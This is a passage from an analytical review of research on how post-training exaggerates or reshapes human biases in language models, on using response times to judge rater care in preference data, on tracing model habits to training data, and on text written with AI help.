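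Jang and colleagues compared models using total variation distance, which for two options is the gap between the requested share and the actual one. If the target is 70% A and a model always answers A, the distance is 0.30. The average distance over five targets, some with more than two options, was larger after post-training in all three model families they compared. For Mistral 7B, it rose from 0.20 to 0.45. Mistral's developers describe the model's post-training as supervised fine-tuning without RLHF, so the effect does not require human comparisons of responses. One possible cause is that fine-tuning examples usually give a single good answer to each prompt, which rewards a model for settling on one.

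In OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, the distance grew at every stage:

| Stage of training | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| After training on preference data | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.442 |

Additional training alone does not explain this. A version of Qwen2.5 trained further on large amounts of code was slightly closer to the targets than the base model (0.168 versus 0.203), while the version trained to follow instructions was much further away (0.540). But Jang and colleagues gave the models the percentages in the prompt, so their results do not directly show what happens to a split that a model learned from its corpus.

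The model often retains the minority answer. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe the 70/30 distribution instead of drawing from it, it gave the right figures. Zhang and colleagues use this in a prompt that asks for five answers and their probabilities. In creative writing, the prompt made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. In the neighbour example, a chatbot that always recommends silence may still be able to report that many people would speak up.

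Further training can also restore the variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured the chance that two answers to the same question match, and divided the model's figure by the human one. With a 60/40 split, two people's answers match 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model at 88/12 would match itself 79% of the time, a ratio of about 1.5, and one at 100/0 would have a ratio of 1.9. On questions from three large social surveys, three of the four models started with typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. After fine-tuning on enough real survey answers, all four were close to 1. On programming problems, some of the models' answers were more varied than people's before fine-tuning. Exaggeration is therefore common with current training methods, but it can be avoided.

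### Moral choices

The best-known evidence that chatbots exaggerate human biases comes from *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2024). They presented 22 dilemmas to several models and to 285 people chosen to represent the US population. In some dilemmas, the choice was whether to break a moral rule for a greater benefit. In others, it was between self-interest and the common good.

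People often judge a harmful action more severely than an equally harmful failure to act, a tendency known as omission bias. The models recommended inaction even more often than the participants did. The result held in a second study of 474 people and in a third study of 491 people, which used everyday dilemmas from Reddit. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than people.

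The baseline here is a sample of Americans rather than the training data, and a further experiment suggests that the difference matters. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed a strong omission bias, but the base model did not. Although the chatbot amplified a human bias relative to the survey participants, it had acquired that bias after pretraining. Post-training may have taught it to avoid recommending anything risky, in which case its omission bias has little to do with the psychology behind the human one.

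*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* shows that a model can exaggerate some preferences and weaken others. The experiment used dilemmas in which a self-driving car cannot avoid killing someone. The figures below show how strongly each feature affected who was spared, with 0 meaning no effect.

| Preference | People | Most GPT-4o models |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | more than 0.5 |
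| People obeying the law over people breaking it | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Younger people over older people | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Sharpening the probabilities makes every majority larger, so it could produce the first three differences but not the last. Something in post-training, perhaps developers' efforts to prevent age discrimination, must have weakened the preference for the young or strengthened an objection to it.

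### Patterns that people do not show

Cheung and colleagues also found that most models had a bias towards answering "no", however the question was worded. If someone asks "Should I report my colleague?" and then "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?", such a model tends to answer no to both. The human participants did not show this bias, and neither did the base version of Llama.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models (2025)* reports a similar result. Acquiescence bias is the tendency of survey respondents to agree with whatever a question proposes, so a model that copied people would lean towards "yes". The models leaned towards "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. When the researchers replaced the neutral labels A and B with "yes" and "no" in English questions, the number of answers equivalent to "no" rose by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

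A preference for "no" can have several causes. Huang (2026) separated them in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* by varying whether the question was about approving or opposing, which answer came first and how the answers were labelled. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for whichever option came second. The model had almost no preference for the negative verdict once neutral labels replaced the words. Its bias was thus mostly a reaction to the answer format, and would be a poor guide to the advice it gives in ordinary conversation.

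GPT-5.6 Luna had the opposite problem. Its ordinary yes–no bias was only −0.08, but with neutral labels it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42, so a simple test would have missed the problem. When Huang let models state their decisions in their own words, the results agreed well with the models' numerical ratings of the same choices. Researchers can therefore measure a model's moral views without most of these distortions.

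#### A taste for text written by models

Chatbots also seem to prefer text that other chatbots wrote. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked models to choose between products from two descriptions, one by a person and one by a model. The models picked the product that GPT-4 had described between 53% and 96% of the time, depending on which model was choosing. Human research assistants preferred GPT-4's descriptions only 28% of the time. For scientific papers, however, the research assistants preferred GPT-4's abstracts 60% of the time, so the models' preference for them may reflect better writing. Laurito and colleagues regard the evidence from abstracts as inconclusive.

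*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analyses the team's 2025 results, in which five models each wrote descriptions and chose between them. All five favoured GPT-4's product descriptions, choosing them 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people. But models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than their general preferences would predict, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A gap of 3.4 points or more would probably have shown up in the data. The models therefore share a preference, and there is no sign here that each favours its own writing.

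Training data may help explain this preference, although Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite it as one that such data are unlikely to explain. Żatuchin refers to research in which models gave higher scores to text they found easy to predict, whoever wrote it. Model-written text is usually easy for models to predict. If human raters reward familiar text, as Zhang and colleagues argue, a model could learn that taste from them and then apply it to model-written text, which hardly existed when people produced most of the data.

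#### Biases from trial and error, and from reports of bias

Bias about groups that researchers made up is a clearer case of a created bias, because the training data cannot contain stereotypes about them. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Addison Wu, Ryan Liu, Xuechunzi Bai and Thomas Griffiths in which models selecting candidates came to favour some of these groups, even though the study controlled the candidates' quality.

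The study's title attributes the biases to "adaptive exploration", in which a model bases its choices on what has worked so far. Suppose workers from two groups each succeed half the time. A model hires one from each group, and by luck the first succeeds and the second fails. If it then hires only from the first group, it never collects evidence that the second group is just as good. People can make the same mistake. The model may have learned this strategy in training, but chance determines which group it favours.

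Models may also pick up a bias from text that describes it as a mistake. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave GPT-4o and a Qwen model reports of what other people had done, in situations where that behaviour clearly revealed nothing about those people's preferences. The models were swayed towards it anyway. *Mimicry Without Understanding*, their paper on these experiments, suggests that scientific papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies. The experiments put the reports in the prompt, so they are only indirect evidence about training. But if training has the same effect, even a careful paper that warns against an unreflective habit could teach it to a model.

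### Less like people after post-training

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how closely models resemble people by measuring how well they predict what people do. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. In one experiment, for example, people saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one key for real English words and another for invented ones. A model reads the transcript up to each response and assigns a probability to every possible key. Its score is the same loss as in pretraining, calculated for the keys that people pressed, so lower is better.

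Base models nearly always predicted people's responses better than the post-trained models built from them. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. Both gaps are small by the usual conventions, but they consistently favoured base models across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Giving the models a participant's age, nationality and other details hardly improved their predictions of that person's responses.

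This result is compatible with amplification because the score penalises exaggeration heavily. The table shows how three models would score on the neighbour question if 60% of people favoured silence.

| The model's split | Average loss | How often its likeliest answer is the person's |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.67 | 60% |
| 40/60 | 0.75 | 40% |
| 88/12 | 0.93 | 60% |

The model that exaggerates the human majority scores worse than the one that gets the majority wrong. A chatbot with a stronger omission bias than people have is therefore less like people by this measure, even though its bias is in the same direction.

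Exaggeration is only part of the explanation. If post-training only sharpened a model's probabilities, its most likely answer would stay the same, as the last column shows, and its accuracy would not fall. Binz and colleagues found that accuracy did fall after post-training, so the models must sometimes have favoured different answers from people. In reasoning problems, many people choose a tempting wrong answer, and developers train models to give the right one. Post-training can therefore remove one human bias in logic puzzles and strengthen another in moral dilemmas, and both changes make the model less human-like.

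The two research programmes also agree that the change occurs in post-training. Cheung and colleagues found no omission or yes–no bias in the base version of Llama, or in Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than its base model did, by 0.28 standard deviations, even on new tasks. Post-training does not have to make models less like people, but it does when the goal is a good assistant, which is usually what developers want.

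### Does bias grow with each generation?

Marin-Llobet and colleagues say that many biases appear to be increasing with each new generation of models, and some evidence supports this. Hofmann and colleagues, in their dialect study, found an especially wide gap between stated and covert attitudes in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Binz and colleagues found that the gap between base and instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

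But the Qwen figures measure distance from human behaviour, which also grows when a model makes fewer reasoning errors than people do. The figures come from a single model family, and most of the increase occurred between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, which may reflect a change in one company's methods. The base models became more human-like over the same period. Binz and colleagues also cite several earlier studies in which human-like reasoning errors tended to disappear from newer models.

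Huang's results do not easily fit a general trend. All 23 configurations of the ten models had some bias caused by the form of the answer, but the amount of bias did not follow release date or model size. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases when it reasoned at length, but several larger ones when it did not reason. Social biases do not follow a single trend either. In the 2026 tests by Vedula and colleagues and by Törnberg, some biases of commercial models were small or reversed, but the penalty for dialect remained.

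The claim is therefore too broad. Some covert biases have persisted through several generations of models, and a few have probably grown, but others have shrunk or reversed. To establish a trend, researchers would have to give the same test, under the same conditions, to successive models from the same company. Marin-Llobet and colleagues themselves call for a shared set of tests and for companies to keep old models available, which would make such comparisons possible.

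### When people adopt a model's bias

A model can also pass an exaggerated pattern back to people. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe hiring experiments by Kyra Wilson, Mattea Sim, Anna-Maria Gueorguieva and Aylin Caliskan, in which people chose between candidates after seeing a model's recommendations. When the model was moderately biased, participants' choices matched its racial preferences almost exactly, whichever group it favoured. They resisted only when the bias was extreme and obvious. A moderate bias may therefore do more damage than its size suggests, because people do not notice it.

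Such an effect does not require explicit advice. In the last of the film experiments by Agan and colleagues, a biased ranking was enough to make people's choices more biased.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that such effects compound, because biased decisions become training data for the next model. This depends on how long the influence lasts. Suppose that 60% of people favour saying nothing to noisy neighbours, and that a company retrains its chatbot every year on what people currently say. Each retraining raises the odds of that answer to the fifth power, as in the earlier example, and one person in ten follows the chatbot's advice.

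If those people keep their new opinion, and a different tenth of the population follows the chatbot each following year, the share favouring silence rises from 60% to 63% after one year, 69% after three and 75% after five. If everyone instead returns to their own opinion after each conversation, the share levels off at about 63%. The chatbot starts out equally biased and persuasive in both cases.

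An experiment that tests people only while they are using a biased model cannot distinguish these cases. Researchers would have to test the same people again weeks later, without the model. Even the immediate effect of biased moral advice is uncertain. Maier told Dolan that it is still an open question how far the biases his team found sway people's judgements.

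## Measuring what a property of the data causes

To find out whether hasty writing makes a model worse, a researcher has to measure how much thought went into each text or rating, and how the model changes with the amount of hasty work in its training data. Nobody can observe thought directly, so the researcher has to use a proxy, such as response time.

Random errors in a proxy make an effect look smaller than it is. Suppose half the texts in a corpus are careful, the other half are hasty, and a proxy sorts 75% of each kind correctly. The pile labelled "careful" is then 75% careful and the other pile 25%. If training on only careful text would raise a test score by 10 points over training on only hasty text, and the effect is proportional to the share of careful text, models trained on the two piles will differ by only 5 points. Systematic errors are worse, because a proxy that also picks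 out educated authors or medical topics can show a large effect even if care makes no difference.

### Fast answers and strong preferences

Response time seems a natural measure of thought, but people also answer quickly when the choice is easy. Psychologists describe this with drift-diffusion models, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it favours one of them by a set amount. Let v be the strength of the preference for A over B (negative if the person prefers B), and let a be the amount of evidence the person requires, a measure of caution. In the version that *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses,

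probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

average decision time = a · tanh(av) / v, or a² if v = 0.

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as av grows. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a score difference of 2av, so the drift-diffusion model makes the usual prediction about choices and also predicts how long they take. The table gives examples, with time in arbitrary units and reading time left out.

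| Rater | v | a | Average time | Chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, no preference | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Cautious, slight preference | 0.5 | 1 | 0.92 | 73% |
| Cautious, strong preference | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 99.97% |
| Careless, no preference | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |

The last two raters are equally fast, so a developer who threw out the quickest ratings would lose the most reliable answers along with the least informative ones, and would keep those of the cautious rater who has no preference.

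*Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015) shows how easily researchers can mistake a quick choice for an intuitive one. In the study, 25 people each made 70 choices between a selfish and a generous way of dividing money. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how strongly each person preferred one option. The options on offer led people to choose selfishly 64% of the time, so more of the easy choices were selfish.

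Krajbich and colleagues also repeated the game in which Rand, Greene and Nowak had found that quick players gave more. In the original, each unit a player contributed returned half a unit to everyone in the group. By adding versions that returned 0.9 or 0.3 of a unit, Krajbich and colleagues could reproduce, remove or reverse the link between speed and generosity.

Extreme speed is still a good sign of carelessness. *Careless responding detection revisited* (Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which response time separated careful from careless survey respondents very effectively. Choosing a cutoff is difficult. In *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students*, students' ratings of how anxious and how relaxed they felt stopped being related when they spent a second or less on each question. Only 44 of 33,626 questionnaires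 were that fast. Questionnaires with nearly the same answer to every question, another sign of carelessness, were about nine times as common.

Above such a cut-off, speed is much less informative. Participants interviewed for *Burden and Inattentive Responding in a 12-Month Intensive Longitudinal Study* said they could finish a survey in 15 or 20 seconds because they knew the questions by heart, although some linked quick answers with distraction. Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017), in *Slower is not always better*, timed 391 people on a three-question reasoning test and found only a weak correlation between time and accuracy. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* points out that the faster of two groups may still have had plenty of time to deliberate.

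### Training on response times

Some recent methods use response time to measure the strength of a preference. They help most when preferences are strong, because strong and very strong preferences lead to almost the same choices. With a = 1, a rater with v = 2 chooses A 98% of the time, and one with v = 4 nearly always does. A developer would need a great many ratings to tell these raters apart by their choices alone, but response times make it easier because the second rater is about twice as fast.

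If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice is tanh(av), where v is the strength of the preference and a is the rater's caution. Dividing this by the average decision time gives v/a. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* reports that, in simulations based on three datasets of real choices, using this ratio made a system less likely to pick the wrong option as the person's favourite. Response times helped little when preferences were weak, but did no harm.

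Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extended the idea to reward models. They proved that, for a simple class of reward models, the error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards if the developer uses only people's choices, but polynomially if the developer also uses response times. Their experiments included real pairs of AI-generated images, but they simulated the choices and response times with a drift-diffusion model. The experiments therefore show that the method works if people behave as the drift-diffusion model describes, but did not test whether they do.

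Disagreement among raters can also make a reward model favour the option they like less on average. Suppose that four fifths of raters slightly prefer A (v = 0.5), one fifth strongly prefer B (v = −3), and all have a = 1. A wins 59% of comparisons, so a reward model fitted to the choices will score it higher. Yet the average preference is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.2, which favours B. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) devised a way to weight each choice by its response time. Their method recovers the average preference from enough data, even if every rater is anonymous and answers only once.

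The test used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. The goal was to estimate how much the group cared about the amount and the delay. With response times included, the estimate was within about 4 degrees of the right direction, compared with 6 or 7 degrees for choices alone. The gain was small because the usual method was already close.

The method assumes that all raters are equally cautious, which is a serious weakness when the concern is careless raters. If the fifth of raters who chose B were just clicking through the task, the method would treat their speed as strong feeling and give the least careful raters the most influence. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary and discuss possible adjustments. Developers would also have to decide whether people with stronger preferences should count for more, an ethical question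 that statistics cannot settle.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each rater's own comparisons from fastest to slowest, which avoids comparing one person's speed with another's, and trains the reward model to give larger score differences to the faster ones. With simulated response times, the method needed 61% to 83% of the data to match an ordinary reward model.

They then tried it on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers. Response time was not a useful signal there. One likely reason is that the workers also had to explain and categorise their choices, which lengthened the recorded times. Ranking comparisons by how much four raters agreed worked better and raised the score on a separate test of reward models by 3.0 points. But agreement costs more to collect, and it mostly reflects how clearly one answer beats the other rather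 than how carefully the raters compared them.

The argument for using response times in chatbot training therefore relies mainly on theory and simulation. A simpler rating task might give better results, but a developer would still need other evidence to tell a confident rater from a careless one.

### Other signs of deliberation

Revisions show that someone returned to their work, and they are associated with longer thought. In *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, participants gave a first answer to each problem and could then reconsider it. They spent 20.1 seconds rethinking when they changed their answer and 11.4 seconds when they kept it. They had also felt less sure of the answers they later changed. A lack of revision can therefore mean that the first answer seemed obviously right. Counting a document's revisions also gives a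 corrected comma the same weight as a rewritten argument, and leaves out any work the author did before pasting the text into the website.

Developers can also ask people how sure they are, or how much thought they gave the task. But someone who has hurried through a task for money has a reason not to admit it, and even honest answers may be of limited use. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked comparisons by whether the rater had called the preference "clear" or "slight", the gain was 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance. Trick questions, such as the statement "I have never used a computer", don't rely on people's honesty, but they can catch careful respondents too. Goldammer and colleagues, who give that example, note that such items may also confuse people and make them less cooperative.

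Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating questions when collecting preference data. This exposes raters who answer at random, but it misses a rater who always picks the longer answer, because that rater will make the same choice each time. Survey researchers therefore combine different checks, looking for people who agree with both a statement and its opposite, and for long runs of the same response.

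The length of a text is easy to measure, but it is a poor proxy for the care that went into it, because it mostly reflects how much the writer had to say or copied. It is especially poor in training experiments because length itself affects the model. If researchers use long texts to represent careful ones, any difference between the trained models may be due to length rather than care.

Quality scores from a language model have a similar problem. They rate the finished text, so a polished falsehood may score higher than a careful note in plain words. They can also reflect the scoring model's biases, such as the penalty for African American English that Törnberg found. A researcher could then mistake the loss of careful writing in that dialect for an improvement in quality.

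The most reliable approach is to control how people produce the data, as Agan and colleagues did when they randomly assigned participants to make hurried or unhurried choices. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups differ in knowledge or taste, but it does not guarantee that people with extra time use it to think.

### Controlled training

The strongest evidence about an effect comes from training copies of the same model on datasets that differ only in the property of interest. The datasets should have the same number of tokens and match in topic, length and format. Researchers also need to test a copy that received no further training. Otherwise, if a copy trained on careful text outscores one trained on hasty text, they can't tell whether the careful text helped or the hasty text did harm. Further training on ordinary text can itself lower a model's scores, as in the "Brain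 Rot" experiment.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether careful medical writing improves a chatbot's medical knowledge. She trains one copy of a model on reviewed articles from a health website and another on forum replies. The first scores 66% on a medical exam, the second 58% and the original model 60%. The eight-point gap between the two copies may not be due to care, because the articles are also much longer than the replies, doctors wrote most of them, and they cover the diseases in the exam, whereas the forum mostly discusses diets.

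To fix the comparison, she hires one group of writers and gives them a list of medical questions. For each question, she randomly chooses one writer to answer in three minutes and another to answer in thirty, with time to check the facts. Everyone writes about 150 words in the same layout. She trains three copies of the model on each set of answers, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the order of the examples. Copies trained on the unhurried answers now score 63% on average, those trained on the hurried answers score 62%, and the model without this training still scores 60%. Medical text of either kind seems to help, but copies trained on the same set also differ by about a point, so the experiment gives no good evidence that the extra time helps. Most of the original gap probably came from the topic, the authors or the length.

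Matching on length can also remove part of the effect. If people with more time write longer answers because they add useful warnings, a 150-word limit removes one of the benefits of the extra time. The developer could run a second version without the limit to estimate the whole effect of extra time, including any that comes through length. The first version estimates only the effect at a fixed length.

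Good matching does not guarantee that a result will hold elsewhere, so the test should include questions unlike the training text. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a theoretical reason why small experiments may also mislead. In one kind of idealised learning, the solution that wins after n examples is approximately the one with the lowest value of

n · L + λ · log n,

where L is its average loss and λ measures its complexity. Imagine a shortcut, such as trusting any text with a confident tone, whose loss is 0.001 higher than that of a more accurate solution but whose λ is 10 lower. The shortcut wins until n reaches about 117,000, and the accurate solution wins after that. An experiment with 50,000 examples would therefore give the wrong impression of a model trained on millions. Ordinary training does not follow this theory exactly, but the example is a good reason to repeat an experiment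 at several sizes before relying on it.

### Swapping the instruction data

Few researchers can afford to pretrain large models several times. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used a cheaper design that they call cross-tuning. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and trained each on both of the instruction datasets that other developers had used to fine-tune them. One dataset, Tulu 2, contains conversations with an assistant, and the other, Flan, contains examples of more than 1,000 language tasks.

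Invented scores for a single bias show why all four combinations are useful:

| | Tulu 2 | Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| T5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The original pairings were OLMo with Tulu 2 and T5 with Flan. Their scores differ by 0.8, but these two results alone can't show whether the base model or the dataset caused the difference. In the full table, changing the base model adds 0.7 with either dataset, while changing the dataset adds only 0.1 with either base model. The table would also have shown if the dataset mattered for only one base model.

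Itzhak and colleagues trained each combination with three random seeds and tested it for 32 cognitive biases. Each test compares answers to a neutral prompt with answers to one designed to trigger the bias. To test anchoring, for example, they asked the model what share of a resource to allocate, with and without first asking whether it should be more than 74%.

They then measured how far apart the models were across all 32 scores. Models with the same base were on average 11% closer together than models with different bases. Models with the same instruction data were on average only 4% closer together than models with different instruction data. The same pattern appeared in fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained.

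The researchers conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining, but their experiment cannot quite establish this. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text, and any of these differences could explain why the base model mattered. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added parameters instead of the whole model. Both choices may have weakened the effect of the instruction data.

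On three of the tests, OLMo showed almost no bias before fine-tuning, which further complicates the claim. The base model scored 0.00, 0.04 and 0.00, and its original fine-tuned version scored −0.13, −0.32 and 0.53. The omission bias that Cheung and colleagues found in Llama also hardly showed before fine-tuning. The base model may still influence which way a bias goes.

The same design could test deliberation more directly. A researcher could replace Tulu 2 and Flan with hurried and unhurried answers to the same questions, and fine-tune several base models on each. If the unhurried answers helped every model, that would be much more convincing than a result from a single model.

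### Tracing behaviour to training examples

The direct way to find out whether a training example caused a behaviour is to remove the example and train the model again, which is hopelessly expensive for billions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Let θ be the model's parameters after training, L(z, θ) the loss on a training example z, and f(θ) the behaviour of interest, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. Then

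influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

The last term is a gradient that shows how the loss on z changes as each parameter changes, and ∇f does the same for the behaviour. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average training loss curves in every direction. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to directions in which the other examples constrain the parameters less. The result estimates how fast f would change if z counted slightly more in training. Dividing it by the number of examples and reversing the sign gives an estimate of the effect of removing z.

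For example, suppose a model has one parameter and learns it from three ratings, 2, 4 and 9, by minimising the average squared error. The parameter is then their mean, 5. Each rating's influence on the parameter is the rating minus 5, so the influence of the 9 is 4. The formula predicts that removing the 9 will lower the parameter by 4/3, or about 1.3, but it actually falls by 2, to 3. With a thousand ratings instead of three, the prediction would be only 0.1% too small.

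The formula is much harder to apply to language models. For a model with 7 billion parameters, H has 49 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it, usually by treating different parts of the model as independent. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers normally stop earlier. Finally, it describes small changes, so it may fail to predict the effect of removing a million documents at once.

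Computing a gradient for every document takes roughly as much work as training on the whole corpus once. Researchers therefore often search only a preselected sample, which may not contain the documents that mattered. Duplicates also obscure a text's influence, because removing one of 500 copies changes almost nothing, even if the copies together taught the model a habit.

Influence estimates also measure the effects of documents rather than of their properties. If the most influential texts are hasty forum posts, the cause of their influence may still be their topic, not their haste. To find out, a researcher would have to compare them with careful texts on the same topic, or retrain the model without them.

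#### The lighthouse keeper called Elias

Researchers can also count how often a pattern appears in the training data. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI to write a story, without specifying a topic. Of the 20,000 stories they collected, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara", "clockmaker" and "lighthouse". More than half mentioned a lighthouse.

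Hamilton and Mimno could look for these words in Olmo 3's training data because the Allen Institute publishes it. The table shows how often "Elias" and "lighthouse" appear per million words.

| Text | "Elias" | "lighthouse" |
|---|---|---|
| Stories by the four models | 2,428 | 3,005 |
| Contemporary novels | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Fiction in the pretraining data | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Fiction in the post-training data | 52.7 | 10.1 |

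Of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data, 3,053 contained one of the 11 words. These stories made up 3.0% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of those in the preference data and 10.9% of those used in reinforcement learning.

Hamilton and Mimno counted words but did not estimate the influence of the 3,053 stories or train a model without them, so *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) goes too far in calling their work "an end-to-end attribution" of the pattern to its source documents. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that the words are too rare in the data for frequency to explain the pattern. They suggest that post-training may favour these stories because they are safe, unlike the many others that involve adult content or copyrighted characters, but they leave that for later work.

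Where the preference data contained a preferred and a rejected story, Hamilton and Mimno also looked only at the preferred one. Preference training depends on the difference between the two, so if lighthouses were just as common in the rejected stories, those pairs would do little to make a model write about them. Counting the rejected stories too would be an easy next step. A better test would be to repeat Olmo 3's post-training twice, once without the 3,053 stories and once without the same number of other stories. If only the first model stopped writing about lighthouses, that would be strong evidence that the 3,053 stories caused the behaviour.

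### Tests that outsiders can run

Which of these methods an outside researcher can use depends on what the developer has released.

| Available to outsiders | Possible tests |
|---|---|
| The chatbot only | Measuring its behaviour |
| The model's parameters | Controlled fine-tuning, cross-tuning, and comparing base and post-trained versions |
| Parameters and training data | Counting patterns, estimating influence, and retraining without selected documents |

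Most commercial models fall into the first row. Testing them can be cheap, and Hamilton and Mimno spent only $180 on their 20,000 stories. But researchers cannot tell from a model's behaviour alone which data caused it, so they usually explain a commercial chatbot's habits by comparing it with open models. The comparison is more persuasive when the open model has the same habit, as with the lighthouse stories, though the causes may still differ.

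Deliberation is hard to measure even when training data are open. Echenique and colleagues note that even the standard preference datasets for language models do not include response times. Outsiders who want to study the effect of care itself will probably have to commission hurried and unhurried text themselves and fine-tune an open model on it. They can do this without any developer's cooperation, but the result will apply to fine-tuning, and pretraining on trillions of tokens may work differently.

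## Text written with AI, for AI and about AI

Researchers who pay people to write can no longer be sure that the text is human-written, because the writers may use a chatbot. The same doubt applies to any text or ratings that developers have gathered since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Cadei and Internò (2025), in *The Narcissus Hypothesis*, call material that people and models produce together "semi-synthetic" and expect the line between human and synthetic data to blur further.

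Asking who chose the words and who chose the meaning helps to sort such material. The meaning of a text is the claims it makes, and the meaning of a rating is its verdict.

| | Who chose the words? | Who chose the meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-drafted, human-edited text | Mostly the model | Both, since the person kept, changed or cut the model's claims |
| Human-drafted, AI-polished text | Both | The person, unless the polishing changed the claims |
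| A rating that the rater asked a model to supply | The model, including any comments | The model, unless the rater had already decided |

One model's writing habits can enter millions of texts, because a handful of chatbots serve more than a billion users. Speechwriters have always chosen words for other people too, but each usually has only a few clients.

AI drafting also complicates the definition of deliberate production. One person may study a model's draft, agree with every claim and be willing to stand by it, while another pastes in the same draft after a glance. The two texts are identical, so their polish does not show how carefully either person considered them.

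### Essays about money and happiness

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini and told the other 45 not to use AI. Of those with access, 28 wrote most of the text themselves, including 12 who refused to let the model write any of it. The other 27 were heavy users, who had the model generate at least 40% of their essay.

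The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy AI users than among people who wrote without it. This is a relative increase, so if 20% of the unaided essays had taken no side, about 34% of heavy users' essays would have. Another model, GPT-4o, classified which side each essay took.

Heavy users of AI rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without AI rated theirs, but both groups were about equally satisfied. Asking writers whether they are happy with a text therefore does not show whether it says what they would have written without AI.

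Part of the difference in neutrality may come from the people rather than the model, because participants chose how much to use it. Those with no firm view on money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write, and might have taken no side anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem, because access was assigned at random, but it would also dilute any effect of heavy use.

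### AI revisions of essays from 2021

A second comparison avoids the problem by having people and models revise the same drafts. In 2021, before ChatGPT's release, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their work. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, then compared the models' revisions with the students'.

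When revising the essays, the students changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than about 5%. The models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns, even when told to make minimal edits. They also changed the essays in similar ways, making them more impersonal and formal, whereas the students' revisions varied.

Polishing sometimes changed the argument too. One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars do not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America is not ready for them. Claude Haiku, instructed to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America is not ready. The edit removed "perhaps" and reversed the student's reason, so the conclusion no longer followed from it.

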